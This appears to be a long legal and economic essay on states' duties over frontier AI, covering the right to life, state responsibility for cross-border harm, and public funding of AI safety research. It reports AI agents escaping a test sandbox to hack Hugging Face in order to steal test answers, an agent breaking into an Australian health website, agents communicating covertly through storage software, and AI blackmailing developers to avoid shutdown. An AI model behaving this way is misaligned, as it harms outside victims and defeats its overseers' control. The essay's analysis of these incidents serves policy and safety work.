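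The article argues that the principle has spread from environmental protection to public health and become a general principle of international law, and that human rights bodies have begun to read it into the right to life. If both claims are correct, states have a positive obligation to act against a grave threat to life even when nobody can show that it is likely. The obligation falls on states because international human rights law does not bind companies directly. To meet it, states would have to license and supervise AI development, much as they should have supervised the rubbish tip, though the article leaves the details to others.

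The first weak point in the article by Druzin and colleagues is its claim that precaution is a general principle of law. Much of the evidence against this claim is in the article's own footnotes. The appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said in 1998 that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as general or customary law. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea gave the claim some support by noting a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, but that case was about seabed mining. Druzin and colleagues also describe the principle's exact meaning as unclear.

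Many of the rulings they cite also concern what a state is allowed to do. For example, the WTO's appeal body held that governments may rely in good faith on the views of a respected minority of scientists when they restrict a product. That ruling would help a government defend its AI law against a trade complaint, but it does not show that a government without an AI law is breaking a duty.

The link to the right to life is also weak. The Human Rights Committee wrote that states should "pay due regard to the precautionary approach" in a list of measures for protecting the environment. Extending this to AI is an argument by analogy that the committee has so far not made. Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the committee considered a threat from rising seas ten to fifteen years away but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia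 still had time to act.

The second weak point is whether a warning that other experts dispute makes a harm foreseeable. *Öneryıldız* seems to offer limited help here. The court held the councils to the 1991 report even though they had contested it, but they had objected to how it was commissioned and offered no evidence that methane was safe. The judges treated the objection as a dispute over authority or a delaying tactic, and every later investigation confirmed the report. Experts on AI disagree about whether the feared harm is possible at all. A survey in which a third of researchers say that a catastrophe could happen shows that the fear is widespread in the field, but gives a court little idea of how likely one is.

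The warnings still have some legal weight. The tribunal in the seabed case held that a state's duty of *due diligence*, which requires it to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm, applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about pollution from a gold mine, Romania lost because it had not properly assessed the risks or informed the public. These rulings support a duty to investigate, so a government that refused to look into extinction risk would be much harder to defend than one that looked into it and then chose modest measures.

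Druzin and colleagues want to go considerably further. They think developers should have to prove that their products are safe, and that states should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms. They concede that there isn't enough international support for reversing the burden of proof. Applied literally, the rule would ban every frontier model, since nobody fully understands any of them. It would also block uses of AI that save lives, such as detecting disease, and the right to life also protects the patients who would benefit. They answer this objection by noting that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a good reason to spend money on safety, but a weak one for a general ban, because Sunstein also wants governments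 to choose the least costly measures that work.

### Frontier AI under the two tests

Suppose a developer tells the British police that a user has been asking its chatbot how to shut down the ventilators at a particular hospital, and has chosen a date. This meets the Osman test because the police know of a real and immediate risk to identifiable patients and have the power to warn the hospital and look for the user. If they did nothing and patients died, Britain would probably have violated Article 2. The conclusion would be the same if the police had found the plan in a notebook.

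Suppose the AI Security Institute tests a new model and finds that it could break into most hospital networks. The finding concerns the model's capability, and perhaps nobody plans to use it that way. A claim would fail because the risk is not immediate and there is no identifiable victim. The Beslan ruling would not help, since officials in that case knew the type of target, the area and the approximate date. A claim based on the risk of extinction would fail even more clearly, because everyone is a potential victim and nobody can say when or whether it will happen. Britain would also have the defence that the duty requires it only to use the powers it has, and the institute has no power to make a company withdraw a model.

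That defence is much weaker under the dangerous-activity test, where a claimant can argue that the state never created the necessary powers. But it is hard to show that building AI is a dangerous activity. A rubbish tip produces methane whatever anyone intends, whereas most people who use a frontier model harm nobody, and those who do cause harm have to choose to do so.

The comparison works best for AI agents that companies run themselves. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test environment, and no criminal was directing it. This is much closer to gas leaking from a tip, because the company controls the conditions, outsiders cannot protect themselves by being careful, and after the first incident everyone knows it can happen. Nobody died, but an agent that got into a hospital's systems could kill people.

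A state that hosts such experiments and leaves containment entirely to the companies would therefore be in a weak legal position. *Öneryıldız* requires rules that make practical precautions compulsory, so voluntary testing agreements would not be enough on their own. Britain could reply that it already has laws on hacking and the security of essential services, and that the court lets states choose their methods. Whether those laws are adequate would depend on whether they cover what happens inside an AI company before anything goes wrong.

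The test is only partly met for criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. The danger is well known, and a court could look at what a government's own experts had told it, including, in Britain's case, the AI Security Institute's letter of 29 November 2026. But a state can meet its duty by protecting the targets. It can fix its hospitals' software and plan for an attack, even though it cannot license an open-weight model that a foreign company has already published. Because the duty must not impose a disproportionate burden, a poor country with no AI industry would not need its own testing laboratory. Whether AI is dangerous in itself matters less for biological weapons, because states party to the covenant must keep such weapons from private groups whatever tools those groups use.

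Extinction remains the hardest case. A court would have no equivalent of the climate panel's reports to rely on. A UN scientific panel on AI reported in its preliminary findings in July 2026 that AI's capabilities are outpacing the understanding needed to govern them. That supports more research and closer supervision, but it doesn't establish that extinction is likely. Judges also usually rule after a harm has occurred, whereas claimants here would have to sue beforehand and persuade them to act on a prediction.

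### Türk's call for red lines

Neither test defines what AI systems should never be able to do. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on those limits. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), Türk said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, as "too powerful". He also asked for independent verification of safety in place of companies' own reports.

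This was a political appeal, not a ruling, and Türk did not find that any state had violated the right to life. He was addressing the UN Human Rights Council, a body of governments that cannot bind states and is separate from the expert committee that wrote the general comment. The EU does have binding prohibitions on AI, but as The Next Web pointed out, they cover uses such as social scoring and do not limit a system's capabilities.

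In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, but governments had not done so when Türk spoke. Such a treaty would make the legal duty much easier to apply, because governments that had already agreed that a capability was too dangerous could hardly call the danger speculative once they learned that a model had it.

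## State responsibility when AI causes harm across borders

When an AI agent breaks into a computer in another country, that country may want to hold the developer's home government to account. Human rights law mostly covers what a state owes people on its own territory, so the claim would fall under the law of *state responsibility*, which determines when a state answers for breaching its obligations to others.

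The standard statement of the law of state responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept that they must. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it, meaning the law treats the conduct as the state's own, and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct includes a failure to act.

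### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Governments are responsible for the conduct of their own agencies. If Britain's AI Security Institute lost control of a model during a test and the model damaged a French hospital's computers, the institute's conduct would be attributable to Britain, even if its staff had broken their instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, so their conduct is attributable to the United States only in special cases.

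Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs a prison, when they act in that role. A developer testing its own model is not exercising governmental authority, and agreeing to let CAISI examine the model does not change that.

Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, set a strict test for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the judges did not attribute the rebels' abuses to it because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations that led to them. Buying a company's models or funding its research falls far short of that test. But if an intelligence agency directed a company to send an AI agent to hack a foreign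 network, the hack would be the state's own act. The state would probably still be responsible if the agent ignored part of its orders, since the commission thought that a state in effective control of people answers for them even when they disobey particular instructions.

Under Article 11, a state is also responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and declared it would continue. The ICJ held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. If an escaped AI agent stole files from a rival and a government kept and used them, that government might adopt the theft in the same way, though merely approving of the theft would not be enough.

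The judges also found that Iran had breached its obligations before Khomeini spoke, because it had done nothing to protect the embassy. This kind of claim suits AI cases much better, because the injured country only has to show that the state failed to meet a duty it owed to other states, not that the developer acted for the state.

### From smelter fumes to greenhouse gases

The duty to prevent harm abroad, often called the *no-harm rule*, developed mainly in disputes about pollution. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada had largely accepted responsibility before an arbitration tribunal ruled. The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 on top of an earlier settlement and, in 1941, imposed controls on the smelter. It held that no state may use its territory, or "permit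 the use of its territory", in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The court never established who laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. It relied partly on a general principle that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The court refused to presume that a state knows about everything on its territory. But because a foreign victim cannot investigate there, it let Britain rely on indirect evidence, such as the close watch that Albania kept on the channel.

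In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. The International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It must adopt suitable rules, enforce them against private operators as well as public ones, and assess the likely effects of a risky project beforehand. Uruguay had failed to inform the two countries' river commission in time, but Argentina did not prove that the one mill actually built had caused unlawful pollution. The court treated its finding that Uruguay had failed to notify the commission as a sufficient remedy.

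The International Law Commission had meanwhile spent more than two decades on harm from activities that are lawful in themselves. Pemmaraju (2023), one of the three experts who led the work, recounts its history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The first of the three, Robert Quentin-Baxter, concluded from states' practice that a state where a danger arises owes others "a duty to contain that danger", but he proposed that failing to take the preventive steps should not by itself give anyone a right to sue. His successor, Julio Barbosa, dropped that proposal but would have let the affected state seek redress only after harm had occurred.

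The commission finished its articles on prevention in 2001, the same year as those on state responsibility. The prevention articles call on states to authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess the risks, and notify and consult the countries that might be harmed. They cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, which seems to suit AI well. But they apply only to activities that may cause harm through their "physical consequences", a phrase that describes a leak of toxic gas better than a theft of files. An AI agent that disabled a dam's controls and caused a flood would be a borderline case.

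The ICJ gave this duty its broadest reading in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The judges held unanimously that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state may breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. A state cannot defend itself on the ground that many other states also contribute to the harm. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but the court accepted that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate companies even when their conduct is not attributable to it.

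### What due diligence requires

Under the no-harm rule, a state that took every reasonable precaution has met its obligation even if a disaster follows. What is reasonable depends on what the state knew, how serious the danger was and what it was able to do.

A state's knowledge includes some things its officials should have found out. The commission argued for years about how far this should go, and Pemmaraju describes how the Bhopal disaster divided it. In 1984 gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. An American company, Union Carbide, controlled the plant. Barbosa proposed in 1989 that a host state should answer for harm only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the risk. He later proposed to presume that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise. Many developing countries objected that they lacked the means to judge what a multinational was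 doing inside its own plant.

The objection is a good one for AI. If an American developer rented a data centre in the small state without AI experts, local officials could not be expected to understand a model that even its makers had trouble controlling. They could still require the data centre's owner to know its customers and cut off dangerous activity. In Luo's (2026) framework, which builds on this idea, a government regulates computing and cloud providers more strictly as harm becomes more likely and more severe, and according to what each provider knows and controls. The United States would have to do more because it has experts, close contact with the developers and the power to regulate them at home.

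A model's unpredictability does not completely excuse a government, which may foresee that a badly contained agent might attack a computer even if it cannot predict which one. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI is shifting the law's focus from what decision-makers intended to effects, causation and what they could reasonably have foreseen. This would be a small change for the duty of prevention, because Canada's responsibility for damage to American crops never depended on proof that it intended the damage.

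### Does the duty cover digital harm?

States disagree about whether they have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but made this a voluntary norm. Britain, the United States and Israel have since said that they do not see enough state practice to establish a binding rule. France, Germany, Japan and the African Union consider the duty binding.

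The doubters have a serious legal argument that due diligence measures how hard a state must try to meet a particular obligation, and is not an obligation in its own right. *Corfu Channel* concerned the passage of ships, and *Pulp Mills* concerned a river treaty and environmental law. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the ICJ warned that its findings on the duty to prevent genocide did not establish a general rule for other duties of prevention. A broad cyber rule might also expose poor countries to retaliation for attacks they had little means of detecting, since international law lets an injured state take limited countermeasures against a wrongdoer.

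In *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021), the international lawyers Antonio Coco and Talita Dias argued that no single new rule is needed, because a patchwork of protective duties already applies whatever the technology. These include the duty in *Corfu Channel*, the no-harm rule and human rights law. Just Security, an American law and policy website, applies similar reasoning to AI agents, saying that states "arguably" have a duty to prevent or mitigate harm to foreign states, companies and individuals when agents developed on their territory malfunction or are misused.

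The patchwork argument is persuasive for the duty in *Corfu Channel*. The judges stated that duty in general terms, and it would be strange if a state could not knowingly host a minefield but could knowingly host an AI agent that was shutting down a neighbour's hospitals. The argument is weaker for broader preventive duties, such as assessing and authorising risky activities in advance, because these come from environmental law and important states deny that they have extended them to computers. A host state's responsibility therefore depends heavily on what it knows, and the incidents of 2026 have steadily added to that knowledge.

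### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack by running them as agents in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. It had disabled some safeguards to reveal the models' full abilities. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models had done it.

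There had been warning signs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records that in May its agents had used Artifactory, a program for storing software, to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July they compromised the program and caused an outage. They then escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw in it. A research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the intrusion, so a public body that examined models shortly before release might never have seen that model.

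No state could bring a claim on these facts alone. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out, so the United States had no foreign victim to answer to. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive also ruled out legal action. In the same article, the law professor Gabriel Weil explained that OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had broken in, but that American law treats an AI agent very differently.

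Suppose instead that the agents had broken into the small state's health ministry and shut down its hospitals' systems for three days. The hack would still not be attributable to the United States, because OpenAI was not exercising governmental authority, no official had directed the agents to attack the ministry, and the American government had not adopted the attack as its own. The small state would have to show that the United States had breached a duty to prevent the hack.

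The small state might begin with sovereignty. According to Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a cyber operation may violate a state's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with functions that belong to government. Shutting down public hospitals would have a good chance of meeting the second test. But states owe respect for sovereignty to one another, and OpenAI is not a state. The small state would therefore have to argue that *Corfu Channel* covers private conduct that would be unlawful if a state had done it. Some lawyers accept this reading, but the American government would not. Some states, including Britain, also doubt that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

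If OpenAI kept the events of May and early July to itself, American officials had no direct knowledge that its sandbox was failing, but they could have known that such models were dangerous. On 11 May, academics had published ExploitGym, a collection of 898 real software flaws, and Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned 120 of them into working attacks. A week after OpenAI's admission, Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the hack had exposed a blind spot in AI policy. Her background gives her opinion weight, but it is easier to call something inevitable once it has happened. On this evidence, a court might find that the United States should have asked how developers contained their tests, but it would be much less likely to find that officials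 had knowingly allowed an attack.

A repeat in December 2026 would be different because anyone responsible for AI policy in Washington now knows that agents escape. Van Benthem recounts that by the end of September, OpenAI agents were known to have hijacked a German website in the spring, and Anthropic had reported four incidents involving an early version of Claude.

The American government could have required developers to keep hacking tests off any network connected to the internet, have outsiders check the sandbox, and report every escape within days. OpenAI reported that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. Requiring the same monitoring during tests would therefore have put little burden on developers and might have been effective, without necessarily preventing the tests from measuring what the models could do. The government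 could not excuse itself by saying that no statute gave it these powers, because under the 2001 articles a state may not use gaps in its own law to justify a breach.

Limiting every model's hacking ability would have been a worse rule. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that when Hugging Face tried to defend itself, it found another American company's model of little use because of the model's safeguards, so it turned to a Chinese alternative.

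### The Australian breach

A foreign government had already been a victim. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to another and broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI wrote that the agent had found a way to make the server run its commands without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

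The damage was slight. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the system had not been "in any way compromised". The second claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, unless he meant the wider Medicare system.

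The delay in telling Australia was more serious. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the email until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

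Australia would struggle to bring a claim against the United States over the breach. A breach involving aggregate statistics and a test file is unlikely to amount to significant harm. In June the Hugging Face hack had not yet happened, and the German hack was not public. The United States had a duty to warn Australia only if its own officials learned of the breach before Australia did. Australia also could not force the case into the International Court of Justice, because the United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

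Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese's government set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had broken Australian law. It later accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review recommended only that the government "consider" requiring companies to report AI incidents, although the article's headline presents this as a requirement. A reporting law would address the delay, but Australia may struggle to enforce it against a company that runs its experiments in another country.

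### What the host would have to repair

If the small state won its case over the hospitals, the United States would have to end any continuing breach, which might mean suspending similar tests until it had made containment rules. It might also have to give assurances that it would not repeat the breach. Reparation can include restitution, such as restoring systems and deleting stolen files, and compensation for losses that restitution does not cover. Where neither is enough, the state may owe satisfaction, usually an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology, though OpenAI's apology to Australia does not count as one from the United States.

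Compensation would be the hardest remedy to win, because the small state must show that the American failure caused its loss. Albania had to pay Britain £843,947 because a warning would have kept the ships away from the mines. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded no money because nobody had proved that an attempt would have worked. To show causation, the small state could cite OpenAI's statement about its monitoring, but the United States could argue that no inspector would have found the unknown flaw in Artifactory.

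If the United States had taken every reasonable precaution, it would owe nothing, and the small state would have to pay for the damage itself or pursue OpenAI in court. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks for a remedy in other fields, including nuclear energy and vaccine injuries. The models it considers include *strict liability*, under which a company pays for harm it causes even if it was not careless, and compensation funds to which many parties contribute. States would have to create these by treaty or in their own laws. Under either, hospitals could recover their losses without first proving that a foreign government had failed in its duty.

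## Safety as a public good, and the case for public funding

Governments do more about AI safety than any court or treaty requires of them. Britain, for example, pays researchers in other countries to study how to keep AI systems under control. The usual defence of such spending is the economic argument that safety research is a public good, so companies will fund too little of it and a government can make up the shortfall. This argument depends on the state's capacity to collect taxes, which no company or charity has.

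A *public good* is *non-rivalrous*, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and *non-excludable*, meaning that its provider cannot easily stop others from using it. A grain of rice is rivalrous, because Sally cannot eat a grain that Bob has already eaten. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that if Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot keep his neighbour Sally from benefiting too. A film in a cinema is a *club good*, because many people can watch it at once but the owner can turn away anyone without a ticket.

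### Why companies buy too little

Suppose ten developers could all use a new method for detecting when a model is deceiving its testers. The research would cost £30 million, and the published result would be worth £8 million to each of them. The total benefit is £80 million, so the project is worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose £22 million. If all ten split the cost, each would pay £3 million and come out £5 million ahead. Even then, each would prefer to let the other nine pay, since it could read the results for free. If every developer reasons this way, nobody does the research. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*. A government can solve it by taxing each developer £3 million and using the money to fund the research.

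The government must also decide how much research to buy. The American economist Paul Samuelson worked out the rule in the 1950s. A society should provide a public good up to the point where the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MB₁₀ = MC

Here MB₁ is what one more unit of the good is worth to the first developer, MB₂ is what it is worth to the second, and so on, while MC is what that unit costs. Suppose three further projects also cost £30 million each, but the second is worth £5 million to each developer, the third £3 million and the fourth £2 million. The total benefits of the four projects are £80 million, £50 million, £30 million and £20 million. The government should stop after the third, whose total benefit equals its cost.

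The rule adds up the benefits because all ten developers use the same research. Samuelson explained that each person consumes the whole amount of a public good, in a passage reprinted in Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods*. A loaf of bread goes to one buyer, so only that buyer's benefit is compared with its cost.

The outcome changes if one developer has much more at stake than the others. Suppose the first project is worth £40 million to the market leader, which would lose the most customers in a scandal about deceptive models, and still £8 million to each of its nine rivals. The leader will pay the whole £30 million cost and still gain £10 million, and the rivals will use the method for free. Mancur Olson, an American economist, called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough from a good to provide it alone.

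Even a privileged group can provide too little of a public good. If the second project costs £30 million and is worth £25 million to the leader and £5 million to each of the others, the leader will not pay for it, although the total benefit is £70 million.

People free-ride less in experiments than this reasoning predicts. In a typical experiment, ten students each receive €10 and secretly choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone gives everything, each student ends up with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything gets €28. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contributions usually total 40% to 60% of the best possible amount. They fall as the game goes on and rise when players can talk face to face.

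There are only a few frontier developers and they deal with one another repeatedly, which should make cooperation easier. But they also compete, so a company that spends money on safety research may lose customers to one that doesn't, a risk that students in public goods experiments don't face. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect companies to do some safety research, but too little.

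### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

"AI safety" covers several things that people might pay for, and the free-rider argument fits some much better than others.

| Part of AI safety | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep people out? | Kind of good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published research | No | No | Public good |
| Evaluation methods | Not usually, but test questions lose value once models have trained on them | Only by keeping them secret | Mostly a public good |
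| Test results on one model | No | Yes, until someone publishes them | Club good |
| Product reliability | Partly, because every use takes computing power | Yes, by charging for the product | Private or club good |
| Reduced catastrophic risk | No | No | Public good |

Companies already have a strong reason to pay for reliability. A law firm will pay more for a model that does not invent court cases, so the developer can recover the cost of improving it without help from taxpayers.

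Testing a single model mainly benefits its developer and customers, and the developer can pay for it. If a government wants independent tests, it can still charge the developer for them. Funding is harder to arrange for open-weight models. Thousands of organisations may want to know whether a downloadable model is dangerous, but none would benefit enough to pay for the tests, and the developer may earn little from the model.

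Reduced catastrophic risk is the purest public good in the table. If nobody uses AI to start a pandemic, everyone benefits, whether or not they paid for prevention. That doesn't mean governments should buy all of the prevention, because much of the risk is an *externality*, a harm to people who took no part in the decision that caused it.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer £10 million and prevent an expected £50 million of harm to strangers and £2 million of harm to the developer itself. Left alone, the developer will not install it. A government could pay the £10 million, but the public would then be paying a company to stop endangering them. If the law instead makes the developer liable for the harm it causes, the developer has £52 million at stake and will spend the £10 million.

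Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what the company is worth. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £5 trillion of damage, the expected loss is £5 billion. A developer worth £500 billion cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only £500 million. It would refuse to spend £1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk. A rule requiring the safeguard would work better, if officials know which safeguard to require. Finding that out takes research, much of which is a public good.

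### When safety research also makes AI more capable

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers how well the idea applies worldwide and distinguishes safe AI, whose benefits cannot be withheld from anyone, from the resources needed to achieve it. Computing power, money and specialists are rivalrous. For example, a researcher who joins one laboratory is no longer available to another.

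The paper's most awkward finding is a "safety-capability paradox": some safety work requires advanced AI, and some of it produces more advanced AI. For example, better *interpretability*, the ability to understand what happens inside a model, may help people supervise models but also help developers build more powerful ones. According to the paper, researchers can separate work such as monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms from capabilities work, but they can't separate much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

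The free-rider argument is weaker for safety research that also improves products. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful, so companies had good reason to pay for it. A public funder can usually add more by supporting work that nobody can sell, such as testing whether a model can get around its shutdown mechanisms. But a government that funded only this kind of work would neglect alignment, which may matter more than all other safety research.

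The overlap also gives states a reason to withhold results. A government that fears a rival's AI more than an accident will hesitate to publish anything that might help the rival. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing such work through trusted intermediaries, or publishing the principles without the sensitive details. But research that only a few allies can read is a club good, so the countries left out would still be exposed to accidents it could have prevented.

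Some researchers warn about "safety-washing", which means describing capabilities work as safety work. Public grants would make this more tempting. A funder can guard against it by asking applicants how their project would improve safety if it didn't improve the model's performance.

### Whose effort counts

How a government should spend money also depends on how different people's efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases, and Scott Barrett, another economist, later applied them to global problems such as climate change and disease. Suppose three countries make efforts of 5, 3 and 1.

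In a *sum of efforts*, the world gets the total, 9. Fixing flaws in widely used free software works roughly like this, since each fix makes all users a little safer. An extra unit of effort is equally useful wherever it comes from, so every country should contribute, but each is tempted to leave the work to others.

Where only the *best single effort* matters, countries making efforts of 5, 3 and 1 give the world 5, and the latter two could stop without changing the result. For example, if someone discovered a reliable way to train models not to deceive people, nobody would need to discover it again. It therefore makes sense to concentrate money on the most capable researchers, wherever they live, and share what they find. One government can do this without waiting for an agreement, although several capable governments may each wait for another to pay.

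However, there is a good reason to fund several teams instead of one, because nobody knows beforehand which will do best. If each team has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67% with five teams and about 89% with ten. Each new team raises the chance by less than the one before, but the first few raise it a lot.

With a *weakest link*, the world gets only the weakest country's 1. Raising the strongest country's effort from 5 to 10 would add no protection, whereas raising the weakest country's from 1 to 2 would double everyone's. The strongest should therefore help the weakest, or all countries should agree on a minimum standard. Containing AI agents during tests is close to this case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because one company's test environment failed, and better containment at other companies would not have prevented it.

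In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that, as theory predicts, their subjects free-rode least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games. In a weakest-link game, the player who contributes least cannot rely on others, because cutting their own effort reduces everyone's protection, including their own. This is encouraging for containment, where a careless company also risks its own systems and reputation. But the incentive fails if a developer thinks the danger is imaginary or a country cannot afford protection.

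The best-shot case raises the question of which government should pay. Suppose a research programme costs £120 million and prevents an expected £2 billion of losses worldwide, spread roughly in proportion to the size of each country's economy. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output, so it would gain about £60 million, half the programme's cost. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would gain about £500 million, so it would still profit if it paid the full cost. Blomquist and colleagues note that states can act as Olson's privileged group in this way, but that great powers acting separately may also push one another into a race.

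On these figures, America has a much stronger selfish reason than Britain to fund research that everyone can use. Britain's spending makes more sense if it also brings the jobs and influence that Sunak hoped for, or if Britain accepts something like Goodin's duty to help people abroad.

### What governments have paid for

Britain has continued to fund AI safety since Sunak's £100 million taskforce. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the AI Security Institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 ministers promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This money pays for the institute's own staff and tests and for outside research.

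The same announcement included £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for cyber defences that use AI agents and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the package at about £600 million. AISI and these three programmes account for £415 million of that. Some of the rest is industrial policy, such as £60 million to invest in British AI companies. Much of the security money is for defending people against AI, which may be sensible but is different from research into making AI safe.

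AISI's grants to outside researchers are much smaller. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, has awarded more than £27 million to about 60 projects in eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and the average is about £450,000. A separate Challenge Fund had £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Under an earlier programme, AISI expected to fund around 20 one-year seed grants of £200,000 to study how AI might disrupt the systems that society depends on. By comparison, UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI of all kinds over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

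Supporting many teams at once fits the best-shot case well, but the funding has been less steady than researchers might like. In February 2026, ministers announced the first Alignment Project grants and promised a second round that summer (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). AISI has since told applicants that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A university team that hired people for the first round has to find money for them elsewhere.

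Other public programmes have been modest too. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, set aside £59 million in 2024 for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aimed to produce mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023, with $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. The European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for help assessing dangerous models. Canada's AI safety institute funds Canadian projects within the Alignment Project, and Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, reports that four Canadian researchers received grants.

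Charities can match sums like these. Open Philanthropy alone offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 2025. Companies may well spend more than either, but they do not publish comparable figures, and it is hard to say what such a figure should include because safety work overlaps with capabilities work. If a team makes a model follow instructions more reliably, a developer could count the team's salaries as safety spending, product development or both.

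Most of the alignment grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge them, but AISI's own research has had more time to produce results. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, AISI and its university partners tested how well AI can change people's political opinions by having nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political questions with language models. Techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A company that sells chatbots would have little reason to fund this research and even less reason to publish the finding.

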